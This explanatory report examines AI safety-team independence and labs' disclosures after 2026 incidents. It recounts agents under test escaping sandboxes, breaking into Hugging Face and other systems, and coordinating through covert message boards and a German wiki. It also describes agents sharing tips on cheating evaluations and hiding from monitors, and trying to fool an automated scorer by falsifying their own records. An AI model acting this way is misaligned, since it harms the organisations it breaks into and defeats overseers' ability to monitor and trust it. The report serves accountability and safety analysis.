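# Safety-team independence and public trust in AI labs' safety claims after incidents

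## What makes a safety team independent, and why can outsiders not simply check?

A small number of companies, usually called frontier labs, develop the most capable AI models. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Most employ a safety team, whose job is to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the company's own models. The company that sells the models therefore also pays the people who judge them, and the public learns what those people find mainly through the company's own publications. After AI agents under test at more than one lab broke into real computer systems in 2026, how far to believe a lab's account of its own safety work became a practical question.

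A safety team is independent to the extent that it can reach, state and act on conclusions its company dislikes. Independence is separate from competence, and a team can have either without the other.

### The work and the documents

Safety teams do four jobs. Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue what its developers intend, and how to notice when it does not. Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Safeguards staff build protections for released models, such as classifiers, which filter out dangerous requests and answers. Others monitor the models that the company's own employees use, sometimes before any customer has seen them.

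The labs divide this work in different ways. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a report card on nine AI companies from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risk. For the index, Anthropic listed teams for alignment science, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model), red-teaming and safeguards. OpenAI listed several subteams under two leaders, one for "safety systems" and one for alignment. OpenAI also said that a reasoning model reads the full history of the coding agents in standard use at the company, including their written reasoning, and alerts staff to actions that may go against a user's intent or the company's security rules.

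The public learns the results from two kinds of document. One is a safety framework, a lab's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set level. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with such a policy by December 2025. In a full framework, the lab describes a threshold, a capability that would make severe harm more likely, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the lab must have certain safeguards in place before release. If it can't, it holds the model back. Several frameworks lack a step. METR found thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. California now requires large developers to publish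 a framework and comply with it, so frameworks are no longer purely voluntary there.

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to its older Preparedness Framework to explain how its practices fit Californian and European law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the middle tier when it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat. Deciding whether a model has reached a tier is partly "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is scientifically reasonable, since no single test settles the question, but it makes the answer depend on who does the judging and whether they are free to judge unfavourably.

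The other document is the system card, which a lab publishes with a model to report its tests and safeguards. The card is the lab's own account of how that model measured up to the commitments in the framework.

### Five conditions of independence

Five conditions largely decide whether a safety team can deliver an unfavourable judgment and have it count.

1. A reporting line apart from product managers. The head of testing answers to the chief executive or a board committee, and not to the executive who has promised customers a launch date.
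2. A budget and computing power of its own. When a test gives an alarming result a week before launch, the team can rerun it without asking the product group to lend it chips.
3. Power to delay or stop work. A release cannot go ahead until the team signs, or until someone senior overrules it in writing.
4. Protection from dismissal for unwelcome findings. A researcher who reports that a model deceived its testers still has the job, and the same prospects, a year later.
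5. Freedom to speak to the board and to outsiders. The team's leader can send directors an unedited dissent, and can describe it to a regulator without breaching a contract.

The conditions depend on each other. A veto is of little use if the team has too few chips to find the dangers that would justify it. Even a team with ample chips may find a danger and fail to stop the launch if it can't take its concerns beyond the chief executive.

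### The three lines

Banks faced a version of this problem long before AI labs did, and their standard answer is the "three lines" model of risk management. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) traces the model to around 2000 and describes its spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, three-quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. The Institute of Internal Auditors, the professional body behind the best-known version, published a revision on July 8, 2026, according to its *Statements of Position*.

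The first line is the people who take risks in their work and must manage them day to day. In a lab, these are the researchers who train models and the managers who release them. The second line, typically risk officers and compliance lawyers, supports and challenges the first. Both lines are part of management. Internal audit, the third line, examines the work of the other two and reports to the board, which lets it raise problems "without undue influence" (Mims, 2026, *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*).

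A lab's safety team may do both first-line and second-line work. Engineers who build a filter into a product and alignment researchers who shape a model's training do first-line work, because they help build the system. Evaluators who test the finished model and can object to its release do second-line work. When one team does both, its members evaluate safeguards that their own colleagues built. Schuett observed that technical safety teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and thought that companies should arguably avoid giving them the second-line role at all. None of this work is third-line as long as the staff answer to management, however independent-minded they are.

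The third line, internal audit, looks weak at AI labs. Schuett wrote in 2022 that research labs the size of OpenAI and DeepMind at the time usually had no internal audit team, while the big technology companies had one that often neglected AI's harms to society. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found that labs commission outside tests of particular capabilities and obtain security certificates, but saw little evidence that these checks cover a lab's governance as a whole or its compliance with its own safety framework. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI are now expected to make someone responsible for giving the board this kind of assurance.

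Nobody knows how much protection a proper third line would add. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk. There is some evidence for internal audit alone. In one survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany, for example, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited ones. But the sample was small, and the survey measured perceived risk. Critics of the model in banking complain that second-line staff are too close to profit-seeking staff, adopt their attitudes, and often lack the skill to challenge them. Senior management can also capture internal audit, as Schuett (2023) warns in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*.

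For AI labs, closeness is probably the bigger worry. Safety researchers tend to have the technical skill, but they work beside the people they check, often on the same model. Cutting off contact would be a poor remedy, though, because the researchers would not hear what the engineers had recently changed. The IIA's *Tone at the Top* (2026), a newsletter for boards, similarly says that independence for auditors "does not mean complete isolation".

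### The information gap

Another complaint about the three lines is that the second line may unknowingly see only what the first line chooses to show it. Non-executive directors have a similar difficulty because they work part-time and rely on information from the executives they oversee. The public has even less access, because the lab holds the models, test logs and emails and chooses what to publish.

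To check the five conditions, an outsider would need an organisation chart, records of who used which chips, the minutes of the launch meeting, some personnel files and a few employment contracts. Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might want into four layers: structural, such as policies and charts; procedural, such as internal reports; operational, such as staff interviews and incident records; and technical, such as logs and code. A safety framework gives outsiders some of the structural information, and a system card gives them selected technical results. The internal reports and incident records, which might show whether anybody listened to the safety team, mostly stay private.

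The Future of Life Institute grades the labs, but it concedes that it cannot independently verify their claims and must assume that official reports are truthful. Its survey helps a little, although only five of the nine companies answered in 2026. In one answer, Google DeepMind disclosed "very minor" fine-tuning changes to its Gemini 3.1 Pro model between the version it tested and the version it released. The summary in the model card (a short document similar to a system card) had not mentioned these changes. The company added that its full framework reports contain more detail, and that it did not count 3.1 Pro as a new flagship under its framework. The changes may well have been harmless, but readers of the card could not have known to ask about them.

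Labs have legitimate reasons to withhold some information. A full description of a safeguard helps people who want to defeat it, and logs can contain private data. Gomez and colleagues, who want auditors to see more, accept that access to technical information increases the security risk. But outsiders can't tell whether a lab left something out for reasons like these or because disclosing it would be inconvenient.

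### Bare claims and verifiable ones

A lab can narrow the gap without disclosing everything if it makes verifiable claims. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) defines these as falsifiable statements for which people can bring evidence and arguments to bear on how likely they are to be true. Many of the promises AI developers typically make fall short of this, such as promises to keep cloud services secure, to report any harmful effects on society, and to act in line with society's interests. Such claims are often too vague to assess from public information. The paper points out that air passengers trust a plane maker because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around it, not because of its publicity about safety.

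Brundage and colleagues take a scheme with three elements from the nuclear and aviation industries. The claim is an assertion about a property of a system. The evidence is what supports the claim, such as test results or design records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Engineers are supposed to write the argument out so that a critic can accept the evidence and still dispute the conclusion.

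Consider a sentence from OpenAI's framework of May 2026: "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default." A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment, and egress is outgoing network traffic. The sentence sounds exact, but a reader cannot tell which models it covers, what traffic "restricted" allows, or who may switch the default off. A verifiable version might run as follows:

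> Every run of an unreleased model, including security tests, takes place on machines that can reach only a fixed list of outside addresses. The head of security approves each exception in writing. Every quarter, an outside firm with access to the network logs tries to connect to other addresses and publishes the number of attempts, successes and exceptions.

A single unlisted connection without written approval would now prove the company wrong. The evidence is the logs and the firm's attempts to break out. The argument is that if skilled people keep failing to get out, a model is unlikely to succeed. A critic could dispute that inference, because the newest models may be better at breaking out than the firm is.

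Precision alone would not be enough. If the lab published the same paragraph but kept the logs private, readers would have a falsifiable statement but no way to test it. Brundage and colleagues also admit that some important claims cannot be verified. "Our leaders listen to the safety team" may be one of them, although a count of delayed launches and overruled objections would provide some evidence.

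Even a well-made safety claim usually rests on tests that the lab designed and ran when it chose to. In an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside the limits its developer had set, the lab chose neither the date nor the conditions, and the victim may have its own records. A reassuring blog post is weak evidence by comparison, because a lab with a poor safety team can write one as easily as a lab with a good team. An AI system is much more likely to escape its containment if that containment is bad, so an escape should change an observer's opinion much more than a blog post does.

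OpenAI's sentence about sandboxes was put to such a test within six weeks, when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. In August OpenAI said it was tightening sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It is hard to say whether the break-in made the sentence false, because the sentence appears in a passage about insider threats and the words "by default" permit exceptions. This ambiguity would have made it hard for anyone to hold OpenAI to the claim.

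Incidents are still uneven evidence, because they come to light more readily at labs that look for them, and a single event doesn't establish a rate. The technology news site The Decoder reports that METR has asked labs to log incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the lab's own investigation. Even in an outside investigation, the lab may control what information is covered. When outside researchers studied the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI defined the period in scope as July 7 to 13, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Greenblatt (2026), one of the researchers.

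## What did the labs say about the 2026 incidents, and what came out later?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could break into software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company sells to the public. The other was a research model, trained to be highly persistent, that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI ran the test, a set of tasks called ExploitGym, on tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that work through tasks on their own using a computer and some tools. OpenAI intended each agent to have no access to the internet or to the other agents.

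Some of the tasks were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for each other in an internal service that supplied software packages, and then found a way out to the internet. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, they ran commands on 41 production servers there and downloaded four private code repositories. By July 19 agents had also taken administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, and nobody at OpenAI had told them to do any of this.

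The public learned of these events in a different order. It heard first about the break-in, then who was responsible, then how it began in May, then about the missed warnings, and finally about a separate group of agents on a German website. OpenAI had not publicly mentioned that group. The order matters for trust because readers can compare each account with what OpenAI knew, or could have known, on the day it published the account.

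### Six weeks of accounts

Hugging Face, the victim, published first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16, announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's production infrastructure. Hugging Face's own detection software had caught the intrusion, and its staff had used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. The company said it did not know which model was behind the attack or whether the attacker had reached any customer's data. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

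In a July 21 post, OpenAI (2026) said the attacker was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing with some of their usual refusals reduced. It called these findings preliminary and added dated updates a week later. The original post described the more capable of the two models as "pre-release", which made it sound as if OpenAI planned to release it. In the July 28 update, OpenAI explained that this model was an internal prototype it had never intended to release. It also disclosed that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other evaluations.

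The updates did not change another sentence. Straight after describing the attack on Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI had written that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". OpenAI had not caught its models attacking Hugging Face, though most readers would take the sentence to mean that it had. The alert OpenAI received on July 19 was about odd activity inside its own systems, and at first its staff saw no link with Hugging Face. They found the link on July 20, when they contacted Hugging Face about some credentials the agents had collected and learned that the company had already replaced two of them while responding to its intruder. Forlini noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) that for about a week OpenAI did not know its agents had broken in.

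OpenAI gave its first long account in a talk on August 5, when two of its staff spoke at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, at the organisers' invitation. They traced the incident back to a training run that began on May 7 and described how agents later attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure. In *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (2026), Forlini observed that companies typically put such details in a blog post or written report. People who wanted the dates in writing had to extract them from the video, as the programmer Simon Willison did. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, lists the deletion of the agents' messages among the steps OpenAI took after an outage on July 4. Forlini likewise wrote that OpenAI discovered the messages and shut the operation down in early July. Three weeks later, OpenAI explained that it had cleared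 the messages only as a side effect of rebuilding the package service, and that the leaders in charge had not realised a message board existed. In the version that circulated after the talk, OpenAI had spotted the agents' cooperation and failed to stop it, whereas in the later version the people responsible had not seen it at all.

On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The most important new facts were the missed warnings, discussed below. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded some agents for the kind of cheating that later drove the attack. In July it had said that no model planned for upcoming release took part in exploiting Hugging Face. It now qualified that statement, adding that a model from the same family as Astra, its next flagship, had regained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems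 on July 19, using keys that other agents had left behind. OpenAI stresses that this model was distinct from Astra and had different later training. Both statements can be true, since the July one covered only Hugging Face, but readers in July had no way to learn from it that a related model had accessed OpenAI's systems.

The same day brought a 91-page report from Greenblatt, of the research group Redwood Research, and two colleagues from METR, whom OpenAI had let in to study the agents' behaviour on terms it set. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, of which about 700 joined the attack. They also corrected the motive. OpenAI had written in July that its models broke in to obtain test solutions. Greenblatt and the METR researchers found that the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of finding each other. What worried the agents was an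 automatic scorer that, they believed, would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. (OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the whole effort gained them nothing.)

This finding is worse than the one it replaced, because an agent that studies its examiner and tries to alter its own records goes beyond stealing a test's answer key and attacks the means by which people supervise it. Roughly 7% of the records the reviewers evaluated contained falsified entries, although every case they saw was small. Their conclusions also need some caution, since they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack.

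OpenAI has a fair answer to much of this. An early account of a complicated break-in is bound to be incomplete, and a company that waited for certainty would leave other possible victims without a warning. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that changing an account in public is good practice. A dated correction records what the company knew, what changed and why, while changing the claims silently would be the real failure. The new description of the prototype and the added accounts fit this defence well. Greenblatt and the METR researchers also worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and a lab that gets only scorn for each new admission will probably make fewer.

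The defence is reasonable for facts that investigators had not yet found, but weaker for facts that someone at the company had known since the spring.

### The warnings of May and June

OpenAI dates the first note on the improvised message board to May 12. An agent in a training run needed a missing file and left a request in case another agent had it. Other agents found the note and replied. By May 26, agents had used the same package service to reach the internet without permission. OpenAI reports that around that time an internal team saw both an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access. In its summary, the company does not identify the team or explain what the team did with this information.

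The second warning came on June 27, when a security tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and understood that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

A week later the agents' activity overloaded the service and took it down. On July 5 responders found signs that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, removed the stolen credentials and fixed the known vulnerabilities. The evaluations resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". By July 8 the agents had built a new board, and three days later they had access to Hugging Face's systems.

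So at least two groups of employees had seen the message board before July 5, but the leaders handling the response had not registered that it existed. This probably affected the decision to restart the tests. Closing the hole an attacker used can seem like enough to restart, unless you also know that supposedly isolated agents are sharing their discoveries and may find another hole. OpenAI admits that it did not yet understand the broader implications when the tests restarted.

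None of this shows managers overruling a safety team, which is the failure that critics of the labs usually fear, and OpenAI's account doesn't indicate that anyone senior heard the warning and dismissed it. But what happened still bears on independence, because a team with the power to stop a run can't act on a danger it hasn't heard about. OpenAI says it is now writing clearer rules about when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules left room for doubt.

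The May observation looks more alarming in hindsight than it may have seemed at the time. The team may have seen little more than an agent leaving a note about a missing file, which is odd, perhaps even funny. The decision of June 27 is harder to excuse, because by then the responders had connected the messages with movement through the network. OpenAI seems undecided about how much blame to accept. It wrote in the technical report that the early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the summary published the same day it wrote "should have".

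Automatic monitoring might have made up for the failure to pass the warnings on. OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in many training runs and in a large majority of its internal coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It also didn't apply the filters and instructions that restrain its public products, because the test was meant to show what the models could do without them. In its answer to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI described monitoring its coding agents "in standard use", and a reader could easily have missed how much that phrase excluded. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that he considered analysing agents' logs basic practice and was not sure why frontier labs didn't do it.

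OpenAI estimates that the monitor it was running in August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. By August, its researchers had tuned their monitoring for this kind of behaviour while reviewing the incident, so the July version might have done worse. An alert also helps little if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as the on-call staff did in June.

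Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed this part of the story, because the company's own investigation was outside the scope of the review. It is still fairly credible, since companies have little reason to invent warnings that they missed, although they may have reasons to disclose only two if there were more.

### Thousands of posts on a German website

On September 4, nine days after the August reports, the Nightingale Collective, a small group of independent researchers, published evidence of a third possible warning. AI agents had been using DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German programming site that anyone can edit, to share tips on cheating in evaluations and hiding from human monitors. Two of the researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the posts in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked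 a German programming wiki in May*.

Counts of the agents' posts and edits on the wiki vary. Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) gives more than 15,000 edits. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) gives roughly 17,000 posts, on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. US Senator Richard Blumenthal put the figure at nearly 20,000. About half the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

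A second timeline by Willison shows how this activity overlapped with the other incident. The first posts appeared on May 24. On June 2 a human moderator cleaned up what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week starting June 16. When they saw that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created backup copies with names starting with Z. The activity stopped on June 22, except for a last burst on July 1 and 2.

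Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers believe these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web and did not need to escape from anything. They also did not break into any company's production systems. But in both cases, agents set up a channel that nobody had approved, used it to help each other cheat, and carried on when people tried to clear it away.

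OpenAI confirmed the episode on September 5, after Reuters had reported it. The date the company first knew is still disputed. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, and inferred that employees had found the agents and shut them down. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged investigation and said it had acted in good faith. As Nolan noted, it did not say when it had learned of the posts. Its denial also covered only the legal team, although the employees had complained about executives.

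If the researchers are right about the visits, somebody at OpenAI would already have shut down a large group of cooperating agents around June 22, five days before the on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue and two weeks before the leaders missed the significance of the message board. This is an inference from web traffic, and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

OpenAI said it had kept quiet about the wiki episode because it resembled misbehaviour the company had already disclosed, and because the industry has no standard for reporting such events. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the company said it was "past time" to define one. This explanation has some merit, since models often misbehave in small ways and a lab that published every case would bury the serious ones. But the missing standard does not explain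 how OpenAI responded to direct questions. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to ask whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says the company refused to answer. OpenAI did send a report on the wiki episode to the European Commission, which would not say when the report arrived.

The delays between events and their disclosure follow a pattern:

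| What happened | When | When it became public | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| First note on the improvised message board | May 12 | August 5 | OpenAI, at Black Hat |
| A team sees the board and forbidden internet access | Late May | August 26 | OpenAI |
| Agents post on the German wiki | May 24 to July 2 | September 4 | Nightingale Collective and Reuters |
| On-call staff let an evaluation continue | June 27 | August 26 | OpenAI |
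| Agents break into Hugging Face | July 11 to 13 | July 16 | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI links its own models to the break-in | July 20 | July 21 | OpenAI |

OpenAI quickly accepted responsibility for an attack that its victim had already announced. It took two to three months to publish what its staff had seen before the attack. The wiki became known only because outsiders went looking, although the agents' posts had been on a public website all that time.

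On September 9 Blumenthal (2026) sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, seven questions to answer by September 24. He asked for a list of every incident in which agents had escaped containment, and cited an employee who had told Time magazine that related incidents had been happening internally for a while. He also asked how the company had failed to notice thousands of posts, when it learned of the websites, and whether it had withheld information from the outside reviewers. Two more questions were about Astra, which OpenAI had launched on September 3 while acknowledging that its reasoning was harder to monitor.

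In his seventh question, which goes furthest into how OpenAI governs itself, Blumenthal asked when the board's Safety and Security Committee had heard about the breaches and whether the company had rejected or failed to carry out any of the committee's recommendations. OpenAI had said in July that it was regularly briefing the committee on the response to the attack, but that leaves open whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June. Blumenthal is sponsoring a bill that would require outside audits, so he was not a neutral party, but his questions are still good ones.

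By September 10, volunteers had also traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, including a high school chemistry wiki, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds consisted of a handful of posts, many had not been independently confirmed, and most had no proven link to any company. A stronger report came on October 5 from the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The foundation said that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the agents failed to hack anything, and that once again the site's operator had found the problem while OpenAI had reported nothing.

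### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement of July 21 prompted at least one competitor, Anthropic, to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests. Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs and that the earliest of the three incidents dated from April. Anthropic published nine days after OpenAI, which is fast for a review of that size, but it had overlooked one of the break-ins for about three months. It urged other labs to conduct similar reviews.

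On September 9 Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which involved an early version of its Claude Opus 4.6 model. Its first search had missed a set of records from tests that also had internet access. Staff found them in August while assembling material to share with METR, so preparing for the outside review exposed the gap before METR had finished reading. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million records and found no further cases. This is somewhat reassuring, but the first set of records was incomplete, and nobody outside the company can easily tell whether the larger one is complete.

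Anthropic's explanation of the causes also changed. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which the company published on August 31, attributed the models' internet access in the first three incidents to a misconfiguration in a third-party test environment. In September the company put more of the blame on the models, which had discounted evidence that the systems around them were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* treats this as a contradiction of what the company had said in July. That is a little strong, since a faulty set-up can explain how a model reached the internet while its reasoning explains what it did there. Still, the company moved part of the blame from a third party's configuration to its own product, which it would not have done if it had wanted only to protect its reputation.

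On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a further incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests. In this case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

Meta and Google have made similar admissions. Within weeks of the Hugging Face attack, Meta said that its models had also hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Later, in September, the Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* that Google's models had entered real companies' systems during testing, which Google confirmed. Both companies spoke after OpenAI had received the first and worst publicity, and after Anthropic had called on other labs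 to search their logs. Their confirmations establish only that the incidents took place. To judge Meta and Google as they can judge Anthropic, readers would also need to know who noticed the intrusions and how long that took, what the companies believe went wrong, and whether anyone from outside has read the logs.

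## How can outsiders tell whether a safety team has enough resources?

Reading the records of tens of thousands of agents takes computing power, staff and time. A safety team without enough of these will miss problems, even if it is free to speak. Outsiders usually look at the team's share of the company's computing power, its headcount, its budget and the time testers get before a release. Some of these figures have come out through company posts, leaks and testers' complaints, but all of them are easy to misread.

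### The 20% pledge

Much safety research consists of training and running models, so chips limit what a team can try. The best-known promise about them dates from July 5, 2023, when OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) committed to this problem "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". (Compute is the industry's word for computing power.)

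Less than a year later, OpenAI closed the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team had never received anything close to 20%. It got its chips through the company's ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between quarters. Jan Leike, the co-leader who had just resigned, wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when the other co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, lost his influence by joining the board's failed attempt to fire Sam Altman, though one said the shortage had existed from the start. Either way, the team seems to have depended on a powerful advocate, which it should not have needed if the company had treated the 20% as settled. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

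A lower and more exact figure came out in April 2026, in a New Yorker investigation quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put its actual share at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for profitable work. The magazine's sources may overlap with Kahn's, so the two reports may not be fully independent, but they agree with each other and with what Leike wrote under his own name.

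Between the two reports, OpenAI restated the promise. In the summer of 2024, five US senators wrote to OpenAI about it (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*). They described it as 20% of OpenAI's computing resources, leaving out the words "secured to date". They asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI was not honouring the pledge, so OpenAI could avoid giving a number by saying that it was. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research over multiple years (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*, 2024). It added in its letter that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. On August 1, Altman posted that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources" to safety efforts throughout the company (NDTV, *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter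 to US lawmakers*).

OpenAI is partly right about the original text, where it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for one problem, the control of superhuman AI, and described the team's work as an addition to its existing work on making ChatGPT safer and preventing misuse. A promise about "safety efforts" in general can include all that existing work, so a company could keep it by relabelling compute it already uses, without reallocating any.

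OpenAI defines safety so broadly that it could relabel a lot of product work as safety work. Its *AI progress and recommendations* describes safety as "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". Training a model to be honest about what it can't do fits this definition, and it also makes a better product. Altman told the New Yorker that the company would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects", Tech Brew reports. Work that serves both purposes is often valuable, but if a lab counts all of it as safety, the total reveals little about how much research it does without customer demand.

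### What a fifth could mean

Even inside OpenAI, the team did not know how to calculate its share. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told them whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The total from which the share would be calculated was also unclear, since "secured" might include chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.

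These ambiguities have large effects when a company is growing fast. Suppose a lab has 100 units of computing power in its first year and triples that every year:

| Year | Lab's total | A fifth of the first year's capacity, held throughout | The same fifth, spread over four years | A fifth of each year's capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 (20%) | 5 (5%) | 20 (20%) |
| 2 | 300 | 20 (6.7%) | 5 (1.7%) | 60 (20%) |
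| 3 | 900 | 20 (2.2%) | 5 (0.6%) | 180 (20%) |
| 4 | 2,700 | 20 (0.7%) | 5 (0.2%) | 540 (20%) |
| All four | 4,000 | 80 (2%) | 20 (0.5%) | 800 (20%) |

Safety research gets forty times as much under the most generous reading as under the least generous one. Many people who heard "20%" in 2023 probably imagined the last column. The phrase "secured to date" suggests one of the two columns before it, but Altman's 2024 post dropped that phrase and sounds like the last column again.

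The wording makes it hard to say that OpenAI broke its promise. If the company was free to leave most of the compute until the fourth year, then providing 1% or 2% in the first year was within the terms. The four years do not end until July 2027. If OpenAI has grown at roughly the rate in the example, it could now provide compute equal to a fifth of its 2023 capacity with less than 1% of its chips, and it may already have done so without outsiders knowing. None of this would have helped the researchers whose requests it turned down. Murati's reported remark also suggests that at least one senior executive thought the company had promised more than it could deliver.

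A second 20% figure, which appeared in August 2026, is easy to confuse with the first. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI extended its automated monitoring to all trial-and-error training and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the extra compute at roughly 20% of "the inference compute being monitored" (inference means running a model rather than training it). Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, explains that the figure applies only to the work the system covers, but a reader who saw only the headline could think OpenAI now uses a fifth of its compute for safety. If a lab monitored a quarter of its inference at that rate, monitoring would add 5% to its inference compute. That compute would go to guarding today's models,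 which is necessary but is not the research OpenAI promised in 2023.

A month later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave more detail about how the company uses its chips than labs usually release. It charts how much of one kind of training and testing went to each class of model over the summer, but it does not give a share for safety research. It does report that from July 20 to August 6, most of the computing power for experiments on Astra went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. Someone must have sorted the runs by purpose to work that out, so the company could probably calculate a share for safety research too.

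An accountant could reasonably file the same runs under either heading, because they tested protections and also helped the company resume Astra's training. When OpenAI restricted Astra further on August 7, the chips allotted to it fell by 59.2% in a week, and other models received about 85% of what it lost. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* concludes that the compute "moved rather than stopped". OpenAI did not say whether any of it moved to safety research.

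### A pledge that outsiders could check

A lab that wanted outsiders to be able to hold it to such a promise could write something like this:

> In every quarter until the end of 2028, at least 5% of the computing time we use, weighted by the speed of the chips, will go to research on controlling models more capable than our current ones. Product filters, computer security and routine monitoring do not count. An outside auditor with access to our scheduling records will publish the percentage within 60 days. The auditor will also publish how many requests for extra computing time our safety researchers made, and how many we refused.

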